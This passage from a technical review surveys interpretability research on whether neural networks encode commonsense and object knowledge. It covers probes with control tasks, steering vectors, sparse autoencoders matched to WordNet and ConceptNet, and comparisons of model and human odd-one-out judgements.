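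That conclusion now looks too strong, although part of the weakness they found remains. Later language models kept the transformer design but grew much larger, and *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) cites studies in which these models became more sensitive to what people can do with objects. It also warns that a model may only have memorized typical uses. Its own test therefore requires substitutes unrelated to the usual tool, so that a model has to work from properties such as weight and flatness.

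*AFFORDANCE20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) hid the object's name. A model could ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about an unseen object's material, shape, size and surface, and then had to say which of eight uses it had. The best of 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, won 45.9% of games, while people won 64.2%. When the researchers named the object, the models they tested chose the right use in 54.6% to 75.6% of cases. The models therefore know more about objects by name than they can work out from properties. But some of the shortfall comes from poor questioning, because models learned little from the questions they asked after the fifth turn.

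In the 2019 study, Forbes and colleagues found that they had to retrain the whole BERT model to get good results, so its scores also combine what it had learned from text with what it learned from the labels. Probes avoid this by leaving the model unchanged. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf et al. reported that models' internal representations are organised partly by plausibility. The Brown study extended that finding to four modal categories and more kinds of sentence.

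### When the probe does the learning

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how easily a probe can learn a task by itself. Their main task was to label each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, using the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these labels from text, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which label goes with which word. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

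selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer to ten units increased selectivity, but dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not do so consistently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, still recommends the random-label control.

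*Is This Just Fantasy?* has no control task of this kind. A suitable one would swap the labels in a random half of the pairs and recompute the vector. In the toy case, swapping the second pair turns (4, −1) into (−4, 1), and the average becomes roughly (0.33, 0.67), which ranks the new pair wrongly. Over many pairs, random swaps should shrink the average towards zero. The study's other checks largely make up for the missing control, because the vectors had to work on sentences from other experiments, and memorising the endings in the original 70 items would not have been enough for that.

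### When the probe reads word cues

If impossible sentences mention fire more often than possible ones do, a probe that detects only mentions of fire will seem to detect impossibility. Researchers can guard against this by holding out whole groups of related sentences and checking whether the words alone are enough to tell possible events from impossible ones.

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, applied both checks to contradictions and paradoxes. The 85 prompts came from 17 families, and each family had an incoherent statement, three rewordings of it and a coherent sentence on the same subject. For example, one family described an object that was entirely red and not red at all, and its coherent sentence described an object that was red on one side only. Lee kept each family together when splitting the data, so the probe never trained on a reworded version of a test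 sentence. At layer 18 of the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 model, the probe reached 79% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on coherent and incoherent sentences. Classifiers that used only the length or wording of the sentence scored between 49% and 54%. The sample is small, and every coherent sentence was written as a contrast to an incoherent one, so Lee does not rule out that the probe picked up some trace of how the sentences were written.

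A stricter check is to test a vector on a kind of violation that was not used to find it. The Brown study's vectors pass this check for inconceivable events. In the larger models, they separated pairs such as a teacher buying a laptop and a laptop buying a teacher. A vector that measured only how abstract the last word is would separate "oven" from "sigh" but not these pairs, since both sentences use the same words. The evidence is weaker for impossible events. Vectors found from violations of physical law also worked on biological and other violations, but all of those came from one experiment.

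### When the model ignores what the probe finds

Researchers can easily read some information from a network even when the network doesn't use it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows this in small models trained on sequences of nested brackets, where the correct next step is always known. Probes could read a measure of distance, how deeply the brackets were nested, and which bracket was due to close next. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the attention that carried information about which bracket to close made performance collapse.

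Hidden states can also affect a model's answer when probes can barely read that answer from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in the middle layers of image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the hidden states for the objects, but changing those states did not affect the answer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that directions in the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model often showed which broader category a thing belongs to, but editing them had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted, whereas two Llama models did relatively well on both measures.

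Researchers can test a direction by intervening on it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an established test by Elazar and colleagues, which removes a direction found by a probe and measures how much performance falls. *Is This Just Fantasy?* used steering instead, on Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. The researchers wrote 30 openings, such as "Someone fed the child with a…". While the model continued each one, they added five times a difference vector to the hidden states at every position. Without steering, Gemma continued the example above with a spoon or a bottle of milk. Steering it towards impossible events produced "new song", "video game" and "snake", and steering it towards inconceivable ones produced "smile".

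The researchers then measured how unlikely each continuation was under the unsteered model (its surprisal). Average surprisal was lowest without steering and rose with the improbable, impossible and inconceivable vectors, in that order. Individual continuations were less consistent. When steered towards inconceivable events, Llama still completed "Someone hit the ball with a…" with "hammer", "bat" and "club", and Gemma sometimes produced stray formatting code.

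The study rightly calls this evidence preliminary. It compares steering only with no steering, but pushing the hidden states in a random direction might also make the output stranger. The order of the surprisal scores could also come from the vectors' lengths, if the inconceivable vector was the longest and so disturbed the model most. Random vectors of matching length would test both possibilities. The researchers also did not remove the vectors to see whether the models became worse at telling ice from fire. The study therefore passes the intervention control only in part, because steering along the directions changes the output but the models may not rely on them in ordinary use.

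Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran the missing comparison for a related property, truth. They told Gemma 2, with 9 billion weights, to answer incorrectly when judging factual statements. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites hidden states as sums of a few features, to identify the features that a truth probe weighted most heavily and those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. The two groups overlapped by only about 12%. Removing shared features changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. A direction may thus affect a model's output through only a small share of its features.

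Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) report the strongest intervention results for plausibility itself in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. They computed difference vectors in ten models with 4 to 32 billion weights, using statements about categories, such as "Some dogs are canines" (true) and "Some dogs are cats" (false). In their largest model, adding or subtracting the vector without rescaling it reversed nearly all of the model's true-or-false judgements in the late layers, but almost none in the early layers. They grouped the statements by the model's own answers and used the hidden states from just before it answered, so the vector may partly represent the answer "true" or "false".

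The same vector also changed the model's judgements of whether an argument was logically valid, a judgement that should depend only on the argument's form. The directions for plausibility and validity had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Validity's similarity to two comparison concepts was much weaker, between −0.17 and 0.13. Consistent with this overlap, the largest model recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 61% of those with a false one. A direction can therefore control plausibility judgements without representing plausibility alone. The Brown study did not test whether its own vectors affect other judgements.

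## Matching internal features to a commonsense knowledge base

Researchers use a difference vector to test one property chosen in advance, such as whether an event is possible. A broader approach is to take the units or features inside the network one at a time and look for the knowledge graph entry that best describes when each one is active. Researchers can then check relations as well as concepts. For example, if one feature responds to dogs and another to animals, the connection between them should reflect the relation in the graph that a dog is an animal. Much of the early work used image classifiers, because annotators can mark exactly where an object appears in a picture.

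### Labelling units in image classifiers

Before transformers, most image classifiers were *convolutional networks*, which slide small filters across a picture. Each unit in such a network produces a map of how strongly it responds at each location. To label the unit, researchers compare its map with outlines that annotators have drawn around objects. The standard score is *intersection over union*, or IoU:

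IoU = area where the unit is active and the concept is present ÷ area where at least one of these is true

Massidda and Bacciu applied this score to three networks trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022). They linked the 672 object labels in a collection of pictures with outlined objects to WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning and places specific concepts under broader ones. The collection had outlines for dogs and cats but none for animals in general, so they merged the outlines of everything that WordNet places under "animal". They did this throughout WordNet, which increased the number of matchable concepts to 1,177.

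Suppose a unit is active over 250 pixels, of which 150 show dogs, 75 show cats and 25 show something else. With invented areas for each concept, the scores would be:

| Concept | Total area | Overlap with the unit | IoU | Share of the concept covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 200 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Cat | 100 | 75 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Animal | 300 | 225 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The best label by IoU is "animal", although no annotator gave an outline that name. The last column is a second score, which Massidda and Bacciu proposed for units that respond to several unrelated things. Activity outside the concept doesn't lower this score, so a unit can score well for each of the things it responds to, but the score can't be used to choose between the three labels here.

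The two scores can produce different labels for the same unit. For unit 196 in the ResNet-18 network, the best labels by IoU were "house" (0.098) and "shelter" (0.035), while the best by share covered were "bandstand" (0.631) and "pavilion" (0.568). All four are kinds of building, but an IoU of 0.098 is a loose match. The IoU is low partly because Massidda and Bacciu set the threshold so that a unit counted as active at only 0.5% of locations. A concept that fills much more of the pictures than that can't reach a high IoU.

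They also tested whether the labels predict what the network uses its units for. In AlexNet, an early convolutional network, they found 27 connected units whose labels all concerned clothing, such as "trouser", "shirt" and "jersey". Removing these units lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points on clothing shops, 6 on gift shops and 5 on dressing rooms, and hardly affected most other scenes. Removing only the units labelled "jersey" lowered accuracy less, and the affected scenes included hardware shops and castles. Because this second test removed fewer units, it doesn't show that removing 27 random units would have mattered less. The kinds of scenes affected are better evidence, since there is no reason to expect that removing random units would affect clothing shops most.

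Researchers can match units to the attributes that ConceptNet lists for each class of object, which avoids much of the work of outlining objects by hand. They have used these matches to help classifiers recognise classes that were missing from the training pictures.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Many units respond to several unrelated things, which makes any single label misleading. One explanation is that networks represent more properties than they have units, by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites a hidden state **h** as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary:

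**z** = ReLU(*E* **h** + **b**)

**ĥ** = *D* **z** + **c**

The first line computes how active each feature is, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second line multiplies each feature's direction, a column of *D*, by its activity and sums the results to get **ĥ**, a reconstruction of **h**. The features usually far outnumber the entries in **h**. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 features for a model whose hidden states have 2,304 entries.

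Training adjusts *E*, *D*, **b** and **c** to make this loss small on average over many hidden states:

loss = ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of **z**)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most features to zero, and λ sets its strength. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the most active features, for example the top 64.

In this example, the hidden state is (3, 4), λ is 0.1, and three features have the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8).

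| Active features | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 3 and B at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B at 4 | (0, 4) | 9 | 0.4 | 9.4 |

Using C alone gives the lowest loss, so if hidden states near this direction are common, training tends to give them their own feature. The loss depends only on the error and the penalty, so it doesn't reward a feature for matching a human concept, as *AlignSAE* (2025) points out. Researchers have to label the features afterwards, usually by looking at the texts or images that activate them most.

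Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find the right features, using artificial hidden states made by mixing 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder reconstructed the hidden states fairly well (about 71% of the variance), but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. They mainly found the most common directions. This is a particular worry for commonsense knowledge, because much of it concerns things that people seldom mention.

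### Word relations in three language models

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find a knowledge graph's relations in language models. Diera and Scherp took 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of four relations: synonymy (the words mean the same), antonymy (they mean opposite things), hypernymy (the second word is broader than the first) and hyponymy (the second word is narrower). Another 1,000 pairs had no relation. They put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "Consider A and B together", which gave 15,000 examples.

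They ran these through Pythia with 70 million weights, GPT-2 with 124 million and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. At every layer they averaged the hidden states over the whole sentence and trained a linear probe to predict which of the five groups the pair belonged to. No word appeared in both the training and the test pairs, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising words. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table gives each model's accuracy at its best layer.

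| Relation | Example | Pythia 70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | happy, sad | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Hyponymy | dog, beagle | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Hypernymy | dog, animal | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Synonymy | happy, joyful | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| None | dog, table | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

Accuracy rose with model size, and the four relations ranked in the same order in all three models. The information was spread broadly around the middle of each network rather than concentrated in one layer, and a layer's full output generally carried more of it than the attention or the MLP did separately. The probe also distinguished antonyms from synonyms, which the overall similarity between two words' hidden states barely did, since opposites such as "happy" and "sad" appear in similar contexts.

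Hypernymy and hyponymy are the same link read in opposite directions, so a model that represents the link properly should handle either word order. Diera and Scherp tested this by swapping the two words in each pair and changing the correct label to match. In Llama, the probe's accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.81 for hypernymy but from 0.89 to 0.65 for hyponymy, and the smaller models showed a similar gap. Diera and Scherp conclude that models represent hypernymy better than hyponymy. However, the paper's examples are inconsistent about which word order counts as hypernymy. The probe clearly handles one relation better than the other, but it is less clear that models go from the specific to the general more easily than the reverse.

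Diera and Scherp then used ready-made sparse autoencoders, with 32,768 features each, to look for the features behind the probe's answers. They trained a probe on the autoencoder's features and picked the ones it weighted most heavily for each relation, 256 in Llama and 296 in the smaller models. They injected these features into unrelated pairs to see whether the probe would now report the relation. They also ablated them in related pairs to see whether the probe would stop reporting it. The results for Llama were:

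| Relation | Net rise in unrelated pairs given this label after injection | Pairs that lost the correct label after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 79 points | 62% |
| Hyponymy | 75 points | 41% |
| Hypernymy | 69 points | 35% |
| Synonymy | 66 points | 24% |

The effects were much weaker in GPT-2 and Pythia, where no injection moved more than 25 points of the pairs.

Hypernymy and hyponymy again differed in Llama, most clearly in the probe's margin for the correct relation over its closest rival. On a standardised scale, injection raised the margin by about 3 for both, while ablation lowered it by 0.94 for hyponymy but only 0.18 for hypernymy. Diera and Scherp argue that many features carry hypernymy redundantly, so removing some of them does little harm, while hyponymy depends on a compact set. This is plausible, but the share of pairs that lost the correct label differed by only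 6 percentage points between the two relations. Synonymy and antonymy also had large gains from injection and small losses from ablation, so hyponymy may be the exception that needs explaining.

All of these interventions changed a probe's output, but none tested what the language model itself would write. Diera and Scherp acknowledge this and make no claim about the model's next word. They chose the features that the probe weighted most heavily and then measured their effect on the probe, so some effect was nearly guaranteed. Random sets of features had less than a tenth of the effect, which confirms that the probe relies on the features it weights most heavily, but Llama may not rely on them. Tiwari and colleagues found such a mismatch in their work on truth. A direct test would inject the hyponymy features and check whether Llama becomes more likely to continue a sentence about dogs with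 "beagle".

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured effects on the model's output, though for single concepts. They used the weights to work out which words each feature makes more likely. For example, one feature in the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 model makes "ice", "freezer", "chilled" and "refrigeration" more likely. In 88–100% of pairs, removing a feature with a coherent group of words like this changed the score of its top word more than removing a comparable feature without one did. But only about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma 2 models had such a group. The exact share depends on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose, and other features may have a meaning that no short list of words captures. Even so, many features may have no natural counterpart in a knowledge graph.

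A concept label also leaves out how things relate. The feature for ice and freezers groups words about cold, but it doesn't capture the fact that ice cools a drink. A network may encode such a relation in how it transforms one hidden state into another, without a separate feature for it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* looks for relations encoded this way. Given "Tokyo is part of", it learns a linear map from the hidden state for "Tokyo" at one layer to the hidden state for "Japan" at a later one. The method also works on names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", which earlier work on hierarchies had to exclude.

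### Whether features form a hierarchy

If features matched a hierarchy of concepts, a general feature would be active whenever one of its more specific features was. A picture of a tennis racket should activate both a feature for tennis rackets and a feature for tennis. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested six types of autoencoder on hidden states from the vision encoders of CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4. Most autoencoders come without a hierarchy, so the researchers built one for each by linking a specific feature to a general one that was usually active at the same time.

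Even an ordinary autoencoder gave a sensible grouping for about a third of its features. But most of the hierarchies had only two levels, and just one type of autoencoder regularly produced more. In that autoencoder's hierarchy for CLIP, a feature for birds covered various kinds of bird, and the one for chickens divided further into roosters, hens and eggs. Angels also came under birds, probably because of their wings. A feature for "pool" covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. These look nothing alike, and CLIP seems to have grouped them because its training captions used the same word for them. WordNet separates the two senses of "pool", so a comparison with it would count this group as an error, even though the group correctly describes what CLIP learned.

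Building the hierarchy into the autoencoder did not solve the problem. In one type with fixed parent and child features, the two were active together as intended, but the children were often no more specific than their parents. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a feature that was active only when its supposed parent was, but in those cases the parent was barely active and the content was unrelated to the parent's concept. Being active together is necessary for a parent–child link but doesn't prove one.

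Grandien and colleagues trace much of the trouble to *absorption*, in which a specific feature encodes information that a general one would otherwise carry. If the direction for apples already contains what all fruit have in common, activating a fruit feature as well adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction. The fruit feature may then stay inactive for apples. They also found a milder form, in which both features are active but the general one gets weaker as the specific one gets stronger. A researcher who looked for a fruit feature among those active for "apple" could wrongly conclude that the model does not treat apples as fruit, when the feature is missing only because of how the autoencoder represents them.

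The opposite can also happen, with specific concepts disappearing into a general feature. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, who use the word "absorption" for this case, worked out when it saves the autoencoder more than it costs. Suppose each fruit's direction is a shared fruit direction of length one plus a part of its own of length α, at right angles to everything else. A text mentions *k* fruits, and the penalty is λ for each active feature, whatever its strength. Using a separate feature for each fruit gives no error and costs λ*k*. Using only the fruit feature costs λ but leaves out every fruit's own part, for an error of α²*k*. The single fruit feature is therefore cheaper when

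λ > α²*k* / (*k* − 1)

With α = 0.5 and two fruits, the threshold is 0.25 × 2 / 1 = 0.5. With three fruits, it falls to 0.375. The autoencoder merges members of a family more easily when more of them appear together and when they differ less. The calculation compares only these two options, but real autoencoders can mix them.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the predicted pattern in real autoencoders, using families of concepts from WordNet and a version of Pythia with 160 million weights. For each family, they measured how much better the autoencoder's features matched the family's general direction than the directions of its members. They expected this gap to be larger in families with a lower predicted threshold. They chose their exact measure using 50 families, then applied it unchanged to new ones. After allowing for family size, the correlations were −0.605 across 75 new families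 at layer 6 and −0.914 across 41 at layer 11. Families with randomly swapped members did not reproduce these correlations. The test on new families makes the result fairly convincing, although the researchers used a different measure at each layer and had turned to this approach after finding that their original one depended mainly on family size.

They also added a family's general direction to Pythia's hidden states at layer 6, which raised the score of the general word in the model's output. Subtracting the direction lowered the score, and random directions had neither effect. This experiment goes further than Diera and Scherp's because it measures the model's own output. But adding the direction of a single member raised the general word's score by the same typical amount. The output thus responds to the family as a whole, and the experiment gives no evidence of a separate "fruit" direction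 with its own role.

A match between features and WordNet also doesn't show where the hierarchy came from. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) shows that a similar hierarchy arises from counts of how often words appear near one another. Finding the hierarchy is therefore not evidence that the model has learned anything about animals or fruit beyond how people write about them, though the hierarchy may be just as useful to the model either way.

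### Concepts that need several dimensions

Some everyday concepts don't fit a list of separate features. Days of the week form a cycle, temperatures form a scale, and colours vary in both hue and lightness. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found such shapes in the hidden states of the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. The days lie around a loop, and the colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. Researchers call a curved shape like these a *manifold*. The colour surface is good evidence that this model represents the order of colours on the spectrum.

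The shapes also affect what Llama writes. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved a hidden state from the typical position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's possible answers changed smoothly. They found the same for temperatures and colours. These effects on the output support the claim that Llama uses the shapes and doesn't merely contain them.

A loop fits in a flat plane, so in principle a small, fixed group of features could describe all seven days. The researchers trained five types of autoencoder on Llama's hidden states, and all of them instead spread each shape over many partly redundant features, each covering a small stretch of it. Among the features representing years, some were active for every year ending in a particular digit, and others carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues call this *dilution*. It would explain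 why changing a single feature often has erratic effects, since doing so can move the hidden state off the curve.

This is a problem for any method that matches one feature to one entry in a graph. A feature for years ending in 7 has no useful entry in ConceptNet, and labelling it "year" would miss most of what it does. Bhalla and colleagues partly recovered the shapes by grouping features by which ones tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other. This found the groups for temperature and colour without any labels. The common method of grouping features by comparing their directions worked badly. Bhalla and colleagues regard their own grouping method as a workaround, because many features take part in more than one shape.

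### What a ready-made graph leaves out

A method that looks features up in a knowledge graph can find only what the graph's makers wrote down. Because ConceptNet had no link between barbecues and parks, a feature connecting the two would have looked like a mistake. CLIP's "pool" and the digit features for years are real patterns that no ready-made graph would have suggested. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, which matching against a fixed graph would discard. When researchers already know which concept they want, simpler methods usually do better. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on autoencoder features did not beat classifiers trained directly on the hidden states. Results like this led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give work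 on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

Some researchers therefore build the graph from the network. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) selects the features that belong to one subject and links those that tend to occur together in a collection of texts. AlignSAE instead trains features to correspond to predefined relations, such as a person's city of birth. A match with those relations shows that the training worked, but is weaker evidence about how the original model organised its knowledge.

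Researchers can use a ready-made graph to check whether their interpretation of a feature is wrong. People easily find a theme in any ten texts, and a label invented after looking at them is hard to test. *Using Knowledge Graphs to Measure and Characterize the Interpretability of Deep Learning* (d'Aquin and Klochko, 2025) turns this check into a measurement. For each feature, the method takes the inputs that activate the feature most and least, looks up the corresponding entries in a graph, and trains a small decision tree to tell the two groups apart by the properties listed there. The tree serves as a rough definition of the feature, and its accuracy measures how well the graph's vocabulary can express that feature. The method ignores inputs with middling activation, so a definition can score well and still fail on ordinary cases. Low accuracy can mean either that the feature has no clear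 meaning or that the graph lacks the right property.

Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with versions whose features had to stay fixed at, or close to, random starting values. On a standard automatic test of whether people could interpret the features, the restricted versions scored 0.87 and the normal ones 0.90. On a test of editing facts through the features, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found one of the model's own concepts, and the field needs tests that can come out negative. The swapped families in the study by Zhang and colleagues are a better check, but they require a graph that exists independently of the network.

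A ready-made graph works well for testing a specific claim, such as that a model groups fruit together, but badly as an inventory of what the model knows. A match is informative if it holds on new concepts and beats a random comparison. A failed match is hard to interpret because the graph, the autoencoder or the model could be at fault. The choice of graph has also narrowed the research. WordNet mostly records synonyms, antonyms, and broader or narrower terms, and experiments on language models have concentrated on these relations. They have not yet tested links such as what a thing is for or what it causes, including the link between ice and a cold drink.

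## Comparing a model's object concepts with people's

A knowledge graph can record that mugs and cups are both containers, but not how much more alike they seem than a mug and a bucket. To study these degrees of similarity, researchers ask people which objects are most alike, get the same judgements from a network, and compare the two sets. They don't have to list the relevant properties beforehand. The conclusions they can draw depend on whether they get the network's judgements from its answers or its hidden states.

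### From millions of choices to a few dozen dimensions

In the *odd-one-out task*, a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. In an example from *VICE* (2022), the objects are a suit, a flamingo and a car, and someone might pick the flamingo because it is the only living thing. Whether people pair two objects can depend on the third. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) points out that people would probably pair a tomato with milk if the third object were a table, but perhaps not if it were wine, since milk and wine are both drinks.

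Most of this research uses THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Covering every possible set of three objects would take 1.06 billion judgements, according to *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. Zheng and colleagues collected about 1.45 million judgements from online workers, who saw the photographs without names or captions.

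Their method describes each object by a list of numbers, one per dimension and none below zero. The similarity *S* of two objects is the product of their lists, entry by entry, added up. For objects *i*, *j* and *k*, the predicted probability that people leave out *k* is

P(leave out *k*) = exp(*S*ᵢⱼ) / (exp(*S*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*S*ᵢₖ) + exp(*S*ⱼₖ))

The numbers start out random. Fitting adjusts them to make the collected choices as probable as possible, while a penalty on their sum pushes most of them to zero, as in a sparse autoencoder. Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions and discarded those whose scores shrank to almost zero, which left 49. The typical object had a score above zero on 14 of them. The researchers labelled the dimensions only after this, by looking at which objects scored highest on each one. The labels included "animal-related" and "colourful".

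The 49 dimensions correctly predicted 63.7% of people's choices on new triplets. Guessing would get 33.3%, and no method could have got more than 67.3%, because people disagree. When the THINGS researchers expanded the collection to about 4.7 million judgements, the same method produced 66 dimensions. The number of dimensions depends partly on the amount of data, so it isn't a reliable count of the properties that people have in mind.

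### A worked triplet

The scores below are invented, and real objects would have dozens of them.

| Object | Food | Red | Throwable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Lipstick | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Rock | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Milk | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

For the tomato, the lipstick and the rock, the similarities are:

- tomato and lipstick: 1.0 × 1.2 = 1.2
- tomato and rock: 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8
- lipstick and rock: 0

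The exponentials of these are 3.32, 2.23 and 1, which add up to 6.55, so the model predicts that 51% of people will leave out the rock, 34% the lipstick and 15% the tomato. If milk replaces the rock, the similarity of tomato and milk is 1.5 × 2.0 = 3.0, and the predicted share leaving out the lipstick rises to 82%. The tomato's scores stay the same, but its redness now has much less effect on the prediction.

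### Giving the task to language models

Du and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the language model ChatGPT-3.5 and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images. According to Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, the study covered 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about the 1,854 objects, made by people and the two models. Du and colleagues fitted 66 dimensions to each set of choices. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret, including one for animals and one for fine-grained patterns. Ramidi and Scharp report "strong alignment" with the human dimensions and with activity in brain regions that respond selectively to faces and to places, but they give no figure for either, so the result is hard to compare with those of other studies.

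The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Multimodal LLMs Can Develop Human-like Object Concept Representations* (2025) presented the finding as confirmation that such models develop human-like concepts spontaneously. The evidence for similar choices is better than the evidence for similar concepts inside the models, because Du and colleagues derived the dimensions from the models' answers, not their hidden states. Consistent, human-like answers imply that the models have the information needed to produce them, but not that the hidden states contain 66 directions, or any direction for animals. The fitting method reduces any set of choices to a few non-negative dimensions, so it would give a similar description of a network that stored the same knowledge in a different form. The comparison with brain activity has the same limitation because it also uses dimensions derived from answers.

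### Reading concepts from hidden states

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, looked inside the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, which had learned only to predict text. They gave it several descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the right word, and then a new description followed by an arrow alone. For example, after "Earth's natural satellite" and an arrow, the model should produce "moon". When given 24 examples, it named 89% of the THINGS objects correctly.

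The researchers used the hidden state at the final arrow, in the next-to-last layer, as the model's representation of the object. For each triplet, they found the two objects with the most similar hidden states and counted the third as the model's odd one out. They compared the results with those from older *word vectors*, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in text.

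| Source of the similarities | Human choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% |
| FastText word vectors | 43.5% |
| Word vectors refined with WordNet | 49.7% |
| Llama 3 hidden states | 52.4% |
| Highest possible score | 67.7% |

Llama's hidden states scored a little over halfway between guessing and the highest possible score. This is clear evidence that predicting text can produce a partly human-like arrangement of objects. But the hidden states beat the refined word vectors by less than 3 percentage points, so much of the arrangement doesn't require a large language model.

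The hidden states did better on other tests. Assigning each object to whichever of 23 categories had the most similar average hidden state was correct for 91% of objects. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also got a direction for size by subtracting the hidden state for an ant from that for a whale, a difference vector made from a single pair. The correlation between scores along directions like this and people's ratings was above 0.5 on 48 of 52 scales, such as the speed of animals, and the median was 0.82. The hidden states also predicted brain activity in three people looking at pictures of 720 of the objects, especially in regions that respond to particular categories.

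None of these tests shows that Llama uses the arrangement. Xu, Zhang and colleagues caution that models may not draw on these representations when they generate ordinary text, and the study included no intervention to test whether they do.

Researchers can also compute odd-one-out choices from the internal activity of image networks. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, did this for VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs. They computed 20 million choices from its next-to-last layer and fitted dimensions to them, which gave 70, compared with 68 for people. Raters judged that most of the human dimensions concerned what a thing is or what it is for, but that far more of the network's dimensions concerned appearance, such as being round, green or stringy, or a mix of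 both. Four other image networks also leaned towards appearance. The choices came from internal activity, so this is evidence about how the network arranges objects, although the dimensions simplify that activity.

### Which training ingredients go with human-like concepts

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared 77 open models to find out what makes some more human-like than others. They asked each model 35,000 questions about 128 of the THINGS objects. Each question asked which of two objects was more similar to a third. They used the model's answers to place the objects in a 30-dimensional space, then rotated, scaled and shifted this arrangement to fit the human one as closely as possible. Finally, they measured how much of the variation in the human arrangement the fitted one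 explained.

Training a model to follow instructions was the strongest predictor of a close match between its object concepts and people's, even after the researchers controlled for the model's other properties. Wider hidden states, wider MLPs and the ability to handle longer texts also predicted a closer match. Models with more weights matched people better on average, but size did not improve the prediction once the analysis included these other properties. Training on images as well as text predicted a slightly worse match, though the sample included few such models.

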